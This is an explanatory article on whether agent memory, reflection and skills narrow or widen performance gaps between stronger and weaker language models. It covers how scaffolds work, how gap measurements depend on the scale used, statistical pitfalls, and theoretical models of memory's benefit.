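# Does agent memory and other scaffolding narrow or widen the capability gap between language models?

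## What scaffolds, agent memory and reflection are

A large language model takes in text and produces text. For longer tasks, such as repairing software or sorting out someone's expenses, developers place the model inside another program that builds its prompts, runs the tools the model calls and records what has happened so far. This program is called a scaffold (many papers say "harness"), and the model and scaffold together make an agent. Many scaffolds now include a memory, which stores notes from earlier work and adds them to the prompt when they might help. Neither the scaffold nor its memory changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

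The capability gap between two models is the difference in their measured performance on the same tasks. For example, one model might complete 80 out of 100 office chores and another 40. If both are run again with the same notebook of lessons about such chores ("the contact list comes in pages, so read all of them"), the gap could narrow, because the weaker model makes more mistakes that the notebook could prevent. It could also widen, because the stronger model is probably better at seeing which lesson applies.

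### What a bare model call lacks

In a bare call, the model receives a prompt, returns a reply and keeps nothing. It can use only what it learned in training and its context, which is the text supplied in that call. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) write in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* that agents "have amnesia", so an agent that struggles with a login procedure today will struggle with it tomorrow unless a person rewrites its prompt.

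Forgetting is only part of it. As Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, point out, a model alone does not settle what it can observe, which actions it may take, where long-term state lives, how anyone checks the outcome or what happens after an error. They give the scaffold six jobs:

- turning raw signals such as logs and screenshots into something the model can use
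- choosing what enters the context
- running the loop, including stops and retries
- converting the model's output into executed commands
- storing state
- checking and constraining the results

Memory falls mostly under storage and the choice of context. It needs both, because a stored lesson can't affect the model's output unless it is included in the prompt.

### One turn of the loop

*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits agents into interchangeable parts and writes the loop as a chain of functions. Suppose the agent has to count the songs in a user's music library.

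1. The agent observes. It has a task description d and a fresh observation o, say the music app's last reply, and the scaffold turns them into a tidy description of the current state, u = P(d, o).
2. It retrieves memory. Out of the history h of everything before this step, the scaffold picks what looks relevant: m = M(h).
3. It decides. The model reads both and proposes a next move, r = R(u, m). Some scaffolds insert a reflection here, which revises the proposal before anything happens: r′ = F(r).
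4. It acts. The scaffold converts the decision into a command, such as a request for the song list, and runs it.
5. It records. The environment returns a new observation, a reward and a signal for whether the task is over, and the scaffold writes the whole transition back to memory.

If two models run in this loop with the same notebook, they receive the same input on the first step. Only R differs between them, along with F if each model does its own reflecting. Once the models choose different moves, their histories also differ, so a small difference in judgement can grow over a long task.

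### What agents remember

The Agentic AI Foundation's overview *Agent memory* notes that people use the word "memory" for a chat history, a file of instructions, a searchable archive and a saved workflow, which solve different problems and fail in different ways.

The most important difference between kinds of agent memory is how long the information lasts. Working notes, such as the plan, the list of folders already searched and the trajectory (the full record of the agent's steps so far), help an agent keep its place in a long task, and it can discard them at the end. The agent keeps lessons after the task ends, so that it can use what it learned from a mistake in later tasks. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, stores the two separately.

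An agent can store a lesson as a whole episode, such as the trajectory of a task it solved, to use later as a worked example, or it can distil the episode into a rule. Chen and colleagues call the concrete records episodic memory and the reusable knowledge semantic memory. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses both. Its agent practises on training tasks, with retries, and then gets one attempt at each new task. For that attempt, the scaffold supplies the successful trajectories whose tasks most resemble the new one, along with the full list of general insights. A model maintains the list by comparing a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or by looking for habits that several successes share. It can add an insight, edit it, or vote it up or down. Each insight starts with a count of two, and the scaffold deletes it when the count reaches zero.

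An episode keeps the details of what happened, but the model reading it has to work out what applies to a new task. When the memory is a rule, whoever wrote it has already worked that out, correctly or not.

Memory is self-written when a model derives notes from its own past attempts, and supplied when a stronger model or a person writes them. The difference matters because a weak model with self-written memory works from notes written by a weak model. *DAEDALUS* (2026) uses supplied memory. In its tests on one benchmark, GPT-5.4 generates and retrieves the memory, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini uses it.

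### How a failure becomes a rule

In the music library example, the app returns songs one page at a time. The agent requests the list, counts the songs on the first page and reports that number as the total. The total is wrong, but nothing in the trajectory looks like an error.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM pipeline that turns such episodes into guidance. After each task, the benchmark's evaluator determines whether the attempt succeeded, and a model reads the trajectory and writes one to three short instructions about what to do differently. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 147 trajectories produced 290 instructions, 62 from failures and 228 from successes.

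Many of these lessons repeat each other. When five tasks run into pagination, each produces a note about it, and a later search for the most relevant notes returns five copies of the same advice. The pipeline therefore groups similar lessons and asks the model to merge two of them only if following one amounts to following the other. It stores the number of lessons behind each guideline, which the paper calls the guideline's support. Merging reduced the 290 lessons to 191 guidelines, of which 144 had a support of one.

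When a new task involves another long list, the scaffold can put every guideline into the prompt, or only those with support of three or more plus those whose original tasks are most similar to the new one. Either way, the prompt can include the advice about pages before the model makes its first request.

The advice can also be bad. One of IBM's well-supported guidelines was to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the app's default was 5, so the agent stopped after a first page of five items and failed a task it had passed without memory. The team reworded the guideline by hand so that the agent would set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty. Support shows only that a lesson recurs, because several agents can draw the same wrong conclusion.

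Designers disagree about what makes a good lesson. Zhao and colleagues ask the model for general, high-level rules. *ExpHarness* (2026) uses a prompt that rules out "Always inspect API docs first" as too generic and requires the names of apps, commands and parameters. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which writes memory for web-browsing agents, discards cautionary advice about checking before submitting, because such entries did more harm than good on other tasks. From a failure, it keeps only concrete mistakes, such as a wrong menu or filter. Fang and colleagues also collect tips from runs that went well or nearly well. For example, an agent that empties a shopping cart item by item succeeds, but the run still yields a tip to use the command that empties the cart at once.

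### Reflection and skills

Reflection is a step in which a model criticises its own attempt and uses the criticism to revise or try again. It can happen before a single action, as in the loop above, or after a whole failed attempt.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) made the second kind well known and reported gains on household tasks, question answering and programming. A model called the actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the trajectory. A language model in a third role then reads the trajectory and the score and writes a paragraph about what went wrong, for example that an early mistake spoiled every later step. The scaffold saves that paragraph, resets the environment and lets the actor try again with the paragraph in its context. It keeps only the most recent paragraphs, usually one to three.

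The evaluator can be simple. In the household tasks, one version triggered a reflection when the agent took more than 30 actions, or when it repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles.

Shinn and colleagues call their saved critiques long-term memory. This can be confusing because the critiques are used to retry the same task, whereas a lesson, as defined above, has to help with a different task.

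A skill is a written procedure for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts that the agent can run. An early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. When the agent writes a program to craft a stone shovel, a second copy of the model checks that the task is complete, and the scaffold then stores the program under a description of what it does. For a later task, the scaffold looks up the five most relevant programs, and new programs can call old ones. Current agents more often keep each skill in a folder. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the folder when a task requires it. A skill can include a tested script that reads every page of a paginated result, whereas a model given only a lesson about pagination has to do the reading itself.

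### Where the methods come from

Most of these methods were developed within two years. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let a model mix written thoughts with its actions by treating writing a thought as another kind of action. A thought doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it stays in the context, where later steps can build on it. In early 2023, Reflexion added written critiques and retries to that loop. Voyager followed within months with its library of programs, and ExpeL applied lessons from training tasks to new ones. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) then had agents extract reusable routines, or workflows, from past web-navigation trajectories and add them to a text memory in the prompt.

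### The test environments

Five benchmarks recur in the evidence on these methods.

- AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps and about a hundred fictional people; the agent does chores by writing Python code that operates the apps.
- ALFWorld is a household in text, where the agent types commands to find, move, heat or cool objects.
- GAIA asks questions with short, checkable answers that take web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning.
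- SWE-bench takes real problem reports from open-source software projects and asks the agent to change the code so that the project's tests pass.
- ARC-AGI-3 consists of small unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

### Three comparisons that get confused

IBM's AppWorld results show how easy it is to confuse the question about gaps with a different one. Here are the percentages of 168 test tasks completed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and by the weaker gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each model wrote its own guidelines and then worked with all of them.

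| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 |

Compare both models without memory and the gap is 39.9 points. Compare both with memory and it is 38.1. Now compare the small model with memory against the large one without: 28.6 points. Someone who saw only that last figure next to the original gap would announce that memory had closed more than a quarter of the distance. In fact the gap moved by 1.8 points, or three tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five tasks as noise. (These are plain percentage points. Another scale could give another verdict.)

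To find how an addition changes the gap, a study has to test both models with and without it. The baseline should be the same scaffold minus the part under test. IBM's baseline is a ReAct agent without memory rather than a bare model call, which is the right comparison for measuring what memory adds.

This nearly misled the same team when it compared two memory systems. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of tasks with IBM's memory and 80.4% with a rival system called ACE, but most of that difference came from the rest of the scaffold. ACE's agent used a different prompt with longer worked examples, and without any memory DeepSeek scored 72.0% in that agent and 79.8% in IBM's. ACE's memory therefore added 8.4 points and IBM's added 9.5.

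Chen and colleagues write that scaffolding "narrows the backbone gap" (the backbone is the model inside the agent). Their reason is that well-matched configurations let smaller models approach the performance of stronger ones. This narrows the gap only if the stronger models gained less from configurations that suited them equally well.

Comparing a small model with scaffolding to a large model without it is still useful to a company that runs an expensive model without notes and wants to know whether a cheap model with good notes can replace it, though the company could also give the expensive model notes.

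## How to measure whether a gap has narrowed

Whether the gap narrowed can depend on the scale, even when each model's scores with and without memory are known. In a hypothetical example, a weak model completes 40% of a set of tasks without memory and 52% with it, while a strong model goes from 80% to 90%.

The weak model gained 12 percentage points and the strong one 10, so the gap in success rates fell from 40 points to 38. But out of 100 tasks, the weak model's failures fell by only a fifth, from 60 to 48, while the strong model's halved, from 20 to 10. The weak model therefore went from failing three times as often as the strong one to failing almost five times as often.

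### Points, headroom and log-odds

A percentage-point gain is the score after minus the score before. Normalised gain divides that by the headroom, the share of tasks the model failed at the start:

g = (after − before) / (1 − before)

This gives 0.12/0.60 = 0.20 for the weak model and 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 for the strong one. These are also the proportional reductions in each model's failures, since each extra success means one fewer failure.

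Normalised gain, the actual gain divided by the largest gain possible, comes from physics teaching. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, compared test scores from before and after 62 introductory courses. Raw gains were smaller where students started with high scores (a correlation of −0.49), while normalised gain had almost no correlation with the starting score (+0.02), so he considered it a fair way to compare very different classes. But Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, found in data on 4,551 students that normalised gain favoured groups that started with high scores. It also treats equal rises and falls differently, counting a rise from 80% to 90% as +0.5 and a fall from 90% to 80% as −1.

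Agent researchers have adopted the share of headroom recovered as a measure, where headroom is the distance between a model's original score and a perfect score. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this share alongside the gain in points, and the two measures can rank models differently. With supplied skills, MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8 points and GPT-5.5 gained 15.8, but GPT-5.5 recovered a third of its headroom and MiniMax M2.7 a fifth.

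Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. At 50%, the log-odds are zero. At 80%, there are four successes for each failure, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. At 90%, they are ln 9, or 2.20. Percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%, so a gap of one percentage point is larger in log-odds there than near 50%.

| Measure | Weak model's gain | Strong model's gain | What happens to the gap |
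|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12 | 10 | Falls from 40 to 38 |
| Normalised gain | 0.20 | 0.50 | Ratio of failures grows from 3 to 4.8 |
| Log-odds | 0.49 | 0.81 | Grows from 1.79 to 2.12 |

With more than two models, measures of the gap can disagree in more ways. If a third model rises from 60% to 88%, the range (the best score minus the worst) still falls from 40 points to 38. But the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, rises from 20 to about 21, because the weak model now scores far below the other two. The rank order doesn't change, because no model overtakes another.

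### Why no scale is neutral

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, describe the same problem in psychology, building on a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus. One of their examples is a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal depends on whether they are measured in speed or in time, and both are valid measures.

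An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor, such as memory, depends on another, such as which model uses it. Loftus showed that stretching or squeezing the scale can remove many interactions without changing the order of any scores. In the invented example, memory helps both models and the strong one stays ahead. In such cases, the gap can narrow on one scale and widen on another. The direction stays the same under any such rescaling only if memory helps one model and hurts the other, or if the models swap places.

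Such clear cases may be rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each in a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and only four were clear in this sense. A reasonable response is to calculate the result on several scales. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, calls an interaction "scale-independent" only if it is statistically significant on every scale considered.

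If the scales disagree, the choice depends on the question. Points show which models can do a job at all, while failures and log-odds show how reliably they do it. A company that pays people to correct an agent's mistakes, for example, will care about failures.

The same notebook could bring the weak model much closer to the strong one at solving a task at least once in several attempts, yet leave it further behind at solving the task every time. Researchers use pass@k for the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k for the share it solves in all k. Suppose for simplicity that all tasks in the example are equally hard and that each model gets three independent attempts. The notebook then narrows the gap in pass@3 from 21 points to 11 but widens the gap in pass^3 from 45 points to 59.

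### Ceilings and floors

A model that already completes 97% of tasks can't gain more than three points, however good its notes are. If a weaker model gains ten points on the same benchmark, the gap in points must narrow, but that is little evidence of which model uses memory better. Starace (2026) ran into this ceiling in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* when he tested whether writing a plan first helps with document tasks. On the harder document tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% with a plain ReAct loop, so a plan could not raise their scores.

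Pass-or-fail scoring can hide gains by weak models that score near zero. A task that needs ten correct steps usually counts as failed whether the model manages three of them or seven. Memory could help a weak model a lot without changing its score, while a strong model that was one step short would pass with only a little help. Partial credit reduces this problem. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to score each run between 0 and 1, so a nearly correct answer might earn 0.7.

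Log-odds correct for the compression of score differences near 0% and 100%, but they can't supply information that the test results lack. When a model fails or passes almost every task, its log-odds depend on a handful of results, and at exactly 0% or 100% they are infinite. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against concluding from such scores that there is no effect, because a test has very little power to detect a change in that range. It is better to use tasks that both models sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

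### Unequal tuning and unequal budgets

Researchers often try several versions of a memory system and report the best. If they pick it using the same tasks that produce the final score, they select for luck as well as quality. Suppose ten versions are equally good and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 4.6 points too high. If the researchers did this only for the weak model, the gap would seem to narrow by that amount.

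Giving both models ten tries doesn't fully solve the problem, because chance usually moves a score near 50% more than one near 90%. It is safer to choose each model's configuration on one set of tasks and then test it once on another. Both models should also get the same amount of tuning. Starace notes that in its study of task length, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others.

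A scaffold that adds reflection and retries also gives a model more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and more chances to succeed, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than from the reflection. The amount of work varies widely between scaffolds. On Starace's harder tasks, a plain ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while a scaffold that planned first and then carried out the plan averaged 6.4. Dong and colleagues set the same limits on rounds, time and tokens in every condition. When a method needs extra attempts, a useful baseline is the same model with the same number of attempts and no memory.

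### Noise, and models that were unlucky the first time

Agents give different results from one run to the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories from three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. A score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

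A change in a gap is noisier than a single score because it combines four scores. If each score has an independent standard deviation of 1.5 points, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points, because the variances add. A narrowing from 40 to 38 points is well within that noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain took about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36. By the same arithmetic, detecting a 2-point change in a gap would take about twice as many runs as detecting a 2-point gain.

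Running each task more times doesn't remove the random error that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

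Dong and colleagues point out that repeated runs are no longer independent if the second can read what the first saved to memory. Researchers can avoid this by freezing the memory before testing. But every run is then affected by the same chance variation in what was saved, so researchers should also create the memory more than once.

A less obvious error comes from regression to the mean, which can make a gap seem to narrow when it hasn't. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 60%, and a memory system has no effect on them. By chance, one model scores 55% at baseline and another scores 65%. When they are run again with memory, both will probably score closer to 60%, so the first seems to gain about five points and the second seems to lose about five. On a chart that sorts models by baseline score, memory would appear to have helped the weaker models.

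Regression to the mean can make a gap appear to narrow when the same baseline runs are used both to rank the models and to calculate their gains. Bad luck in those runs lowers a model's rank and inflates its gain. Ranking models by a separate set of runs, or by another benchmark, and measuring their gains against a fresh baseline avoids this problem. The same applies to tasks, since rerunning only the ones a model failed will show some improvement even if nothing has been added.

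### Testing the change in the gap

Showing that memory helps weak models more than strong ones requires testing the difference between their gains, which statisticians call a scaffold-by-model interaction. Researchers often test each model separately instead, and conclude that memory helps the weak model more because only its gain is significant. But the strong model's gain may be just as large and only less certain.

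In points, the calculation is simple. For each task, take

(weak with memory − weak without) − (strong with memory − strong without)

and average the results over all tasks. In the invented example this comes to 12 − 10 = 2 points of narrowing. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that average, is the standard deviation of the task-level values divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

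Pairing means subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the subtraction removes much of the variation due to shared difficulty. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference between the models.

On the log-odds scale, the usual tool is a logistic regression:

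ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·S + c·M + k·S·M + u

S is 1 for the strong model and 0 for the weak one, M is 1 with memory and 0 without, and u adjusts for the difficulty of each task. The important term is k, the extra benefit the strong model gets from memory. Ignoring u, k is 0.33 in the example, where memory multiplies the weak model's odds of success by 1.6 and the strong model's by 2.25.

Starace used a larger version of this regression for three scaffolds and five models. He fitted it with and without the interaction terms and found that including them improved the fit by more than chance would. Such a result shows only that the effects differ between models. The sign and size of each interaction term are needed to tell whether weaker models gained more.

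If the four scores in the example came from independent samples, it would take about 7,000 tasks in each condition for a 95% interval to exclude zero narrowing in points, and about 900 to establish the widening in log-odds. Pairing would lower both figures. With 100 tasks, there would be little evidence that the gap had either narrowed or widened.

Many agent studies calculate their intervals with a clustered bootstrap, which works as follows.

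1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark until there are as many as it contains, allowing repeats. Some tasks will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, include every attempt by both models, with and without memory.
3. Recalculate the change in the gap from this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times (Starace did 5,000) and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

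Keeping each task's results together matters because three attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of three tasks. Treating related results as independent can make an interval far too narrow. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The method also needs enough tasks to draw from. SkillBuffBench currently has four, so resampling them can produce only 35 different combinations.

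### A checklist for claims that a gap closed

- Find all four scores, not just the small model's with memory and the large one's without.
- Recalculate the change in points, failures and log-odds. If they disagree, decide whether the question is about doing the job at all or doing it reliably.
- See whether either model scored close to 0% or 100%.
- Check that both models had equal tuning on separate tasks, and similar budgets.
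- Look for an interval around the change in the gap itself, based on paired tasks and repeated runs.
- If a chart sorts models by baseline, check that the ranking and the gains came from different runs.

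## Theory: why memory could favour weaker or stronger models

The note about paginated song lists helps only a model that would otherwise count the first page and stop. If most notes are like this, memory substitutes for ability and should narrow the capability gap between models.

But an agent that learns from its own attempts must notice its mistake, work out the cause, write down the lesson, find it again later and act on it. If weak models do these things badly, memory helps stronger models more and should widen the gap.

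### Memory as a substitute

A written procedure in memory can spare a model from having to invent the steps. A list of the folders already searched can spare it from reconstructing its progress from a long transcript, and a warning about a past mistake can keep it from repeating that mistake. A strong model may manage all of this without notes, so the same notes would help a weak model more.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes agent memory as turning recall into recognition. The scaffold selects the relevant history, and the model only has to recognise what matters in it. The model still does the interpretation and judgement.

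Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize part of the argument in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that some other observation came earlier, as a folded page corner shows that someone has been reading. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can forget at least one observation in that history without losing any information about what comes next.

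They also trained small agents to find a goal on a grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the floor earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. These were simple learners rather than language models, and not every kind of path helped. The result compares a small agent with help to a large one without, so it shows that outside marks can replace internal capacity, but not that large agents gain less from them.

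### What a scaffold can add to a model

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) use complexity theory to show how much outside record-keeping can add to a model's abilities. They define a scaffold as any algorithm that can query a fixed model and use its answers. They then train a second model, the student, on records of the scaffolded model's work, and ask whether the student can match the scaffolded model in a single reply without the scaffold.

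Their theorem concerns finding a route. Take a map of one-way streets with N junctions, and ask whether a driver can get from junction s to junction t. The model inside the scaffold only answers whether a street runs directly from one junction to another, which it can look up in a table. The scaffold does the rest:

1. Start a list of reachable junctions containing only s.
2. Take a junction on the list and ask the model which others it leads to directly.
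3. Add any new ones to the list.
4. Stop when t appears or when every junction on the list has had its turn.

This takes at most N² questions and a memory that grows in proportion to N. The student has to answer from the whole map at once, with a fixed number of layers and written reasoning that may grow only with the logarithm of the map's size. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits can compute. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. If NL is not contained in TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproved, no student of this kind can answer correctly for every map.

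The theorem covers maps of unlimited size, so a student could still do well on all the maps anyone cares about. Longer reasoning or more layers can also overcome the limit. The experiments show a similar pattern on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba with 1.7 billion weights, scored 43.6% in a scaffold that called it 85 times. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, while a student with 4 billion weights matched the scaffold's score.

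The student imitates the scaffolded model, so none of this compares a weak model with a strong one. On the route-finding task, though, the scaffold removes any gap between two models that always answer the street questions correctly, because both will solve every map inside it, however much they differ in other ways.

A scaffold can make models equal if the weak one performs each step reliably, but it can magnify small differences if not. Suppose a search needs 100 correct answers in a row and nothing checks them. A model that is right 99.9% of the time completes the search in 90% of cases, while one that is right 99% of the time completes it in 37%. A difference of less than one point per answer becomes a gap of about 54 points in completed searches.

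### Memory as a complement

To use its own memory, a model also has to recognise an error, write the lesson, retrieve it and apply it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently, all four succeed 66% of the time. At 60% per step, the figure falls to 13%.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents load and follow written skills on SkillsBench. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model from Anthropic, loaded at least one skill in 96% of its attempts, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B did so in 25%. When a skill was loaded, Opus followed it 76% of the time and Qwen3-32B 14%, as rated by a judge model. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts in which each model loaded and followed a skill, which is about 72% for Opus and less than 4% for Qwen3-32B.

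Some of these failures look easy to fix. In one case Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put its request to load it inside a longer command, which the environment did not accept. A scaffold that loaded skills automatically would avoid this. Failure to follow a skill is harder to fix. In another case the model loaded a skill, treated it as a finished script and gave up when the first attempt failed, although the skill listed alternatives. Its adherence, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

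*Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (Ji, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where notes don't make up for missing skill. The agent wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A note can suggest a proof tactic, but the model still has to carry it out. Accumulating memories raised the agent's success rate by less than 3%, even when the scaffold retrieved eight memories per task instead of two, and basic syntax errors became more common as the memory grew.

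Ji and colleagues contrast such skills with facts that change, like the name of a command in a software interface. This distinction limits both arguments. A model cannot work out from ability alone that an app returns five items per page by default, so a strong model may need a note saying so as much as a weak one.

### Does error-spotting improve with scale?

An agent can't learn from a mistake that it doesn't notice. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so even weak models might be able to notice their mistakes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Mind the Gap* by having a model write 128 answers to each problem, rate every answer itself and keep those it rated highly. They call the resulting rise in accuracy the generation-verification gap. Their relative version divides this rise by the largest rise possible.

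On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew steadily with the model's training compute under some rating methods, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. Better models therefore recovered a larger share of their failures, but had fewer to recover. The smallest models gained nothing under nearly every method, although they could solve some of the problems.

A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a weak model to check. Song and colleagues gave models small sudoku puzzles, where checking means looking for repeated numbers. Rating its own answers raised Qwen-2 72B's score by 17 points, from a starting score of 8.8%, but did not improve the 7B version's score of 2.1%. On trivia questions, no model gained as much as a point, perhaps because checking an answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it.

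Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a more complicated pattern for facts, in which the gap between confirming a fact and stating it opens and then closes. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout. At first the models could neither state a fact nor confirm it. Then they could confirm it but not state it, and with more training most could do both, usually sooner if they were larger. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same sequence on real data, from lottery numbers, which get little coverage, to share prices, which get a lot. The tests varied exposure to each fact rather than general ability, but they are a case where self-checking has most to offer at the middle stage, when a model can confirm a fact it cannot yet state.

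Recognising an error also helps only if the correction is right. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models often changed right answers to wrong ones during feedback, but it finds no consensus on whether larger or smaller models are better suited to self-improvement.

### A simple model of the gain

The two arguments can be put into one formula. Suppose a model completes a share b of its tasks without memory, and memory rescues each failed task with probability q without spoiling any success. Then

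gain = (1 − b)·q

The headroom, 1 − b, shrinks as models improve. The rescue rate q (the normalised gain) may rise with ability if memory complements it. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Model | b | q | Gain in points | Score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 28% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 70% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.7 | 7 | 97% |

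The middle model gains most, so its lead over the weak model grows from 30 points to 42, and the strong model's lead over it shrinks from 40 to 27. The gap between the weak and strong models barely changes, from 70 points to 69. Three studies that each compared a different pair of these models could therefore correctly report widening, narrowing and almost no change.

Whether the middle model gains most also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the gains are 0.44, 0.85 and 1.28, so the strong model gains most.

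The gap between two models narrows in points if the weak model's rescue rate exceeds the strong model's rescue rate multiplied by the ratio of the strong model's headroom to the weak model's. Here that ratio is 0.1/0.8, so the weak model's rescue rate only has to be more than an eighth of the strong model's. If the rescue rate q were the same for every model, all gaps in points would shrink by the proportion q, while the ratio between the models' failure rates would stay the same.

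If q rises in proportion to b, the gain is largest for a model that starts at 50%. If using memory takes four steps and the chance of success at each is proportional to b, q rises with the fourth power of b and the gain is largest for a model that starts at 80%. The largest gain therefore shifts to stronger models as the memory system becomes harder to use.

### Strong models' remaining failures

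The illustration assumes that q keeps rising, but it might fall again if strong models fail only at tasks where notes are little help. Li (2026) proposes this in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* as the error depth hypothesis. It holds that weak models make many arithmetic slips, which a second look can fix, while strong models' rarer errors come from misunderstanding the problem. Li's evidence is thin because the strongest model made only 30 errors. Song and colleagues found some independent support, since a given checker helped less when the answers came from a stronger model.

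Lin and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified fit the hypothesis better than they fit a simple ceiling. Skills distilled from past attempts added 4.4 points for Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for the larger Qwen3-235B and 2.6 for Opus 4.6. Lin and colleagues suggest that Opus had little room to improve, but it started at 74.2% and so still failed a quarter of the tasks. Dividing each gain by the headroom gives rescue rates of about 5%, 24% and 10%. The rescue rate itself peaked in the middle. (They report each model's best result with any of three skill-writing models, which inflates the gains somewhat.)

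### When memory does harm

The formula also leaves out tasks that memory spoils. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, include them in an equation for a model that revises its own answers. With CL as the chance that a right answer stays right and CS as the chance that a wrong one gets fixed,

new score = b·CL + (1 − b)·CS

If CL is 1, this reduces to the formula above, with CS in place of q. If CL is lower, strong models have more to lose because they complete more tasks without memory. If memory makes each model in the illustration fail a tenth of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, the weak model's gain falls from 8 points to 6, and the strong model's gain of 7 points becomes a loss of 2.

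Something like this may have happened in *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models the same memories for fixing software bugs. Three weaker models improved or held steady, while two stronger ones did worse. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%, a loss of eight tasks out of 99, though in a single run. But weak models may also be more easily misled. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), agents inherited notes that were partly out of date. When many notes were stale, they hurt a model with 1.7 billion weights most, even more than one with 0.6 billion, while models with 4 billion or more still benefited from the notes.

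Yang and colleagues' equation also describes repeated revision. If CL and CS stay constant from round to round, the final score depends only on them, not on the starting score. With a perfect checker, which never lets a right answer be changed, every model approaches 100% and all gaps eventually close. This supports pairing weak models with reliable outside tests, but it assumes that every failed task has some chance of being fixed. Jayaram and colleagues concluded from IBM's trials that memory helps a model complete tasks it nearly solved, but not tasks it can't do at all.

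### What changes with a stronger author

With supplied memory, the weak model no longer has to do the first part of the chain itself. The rescue rate q is the chance that the memory contains a useful lesson times the chance that the model applies it. The weak model's rate of 0.1 could be 0.25 × 0.4. If the supplied memory always contained a useful lesson, the rate would rise to 0.4 and the gain would rise from 8 points to 32. If the other models' results stayed the same, the weak model would gain more than either of them, and its gap to the strong model would shrink from 70 points to 45.

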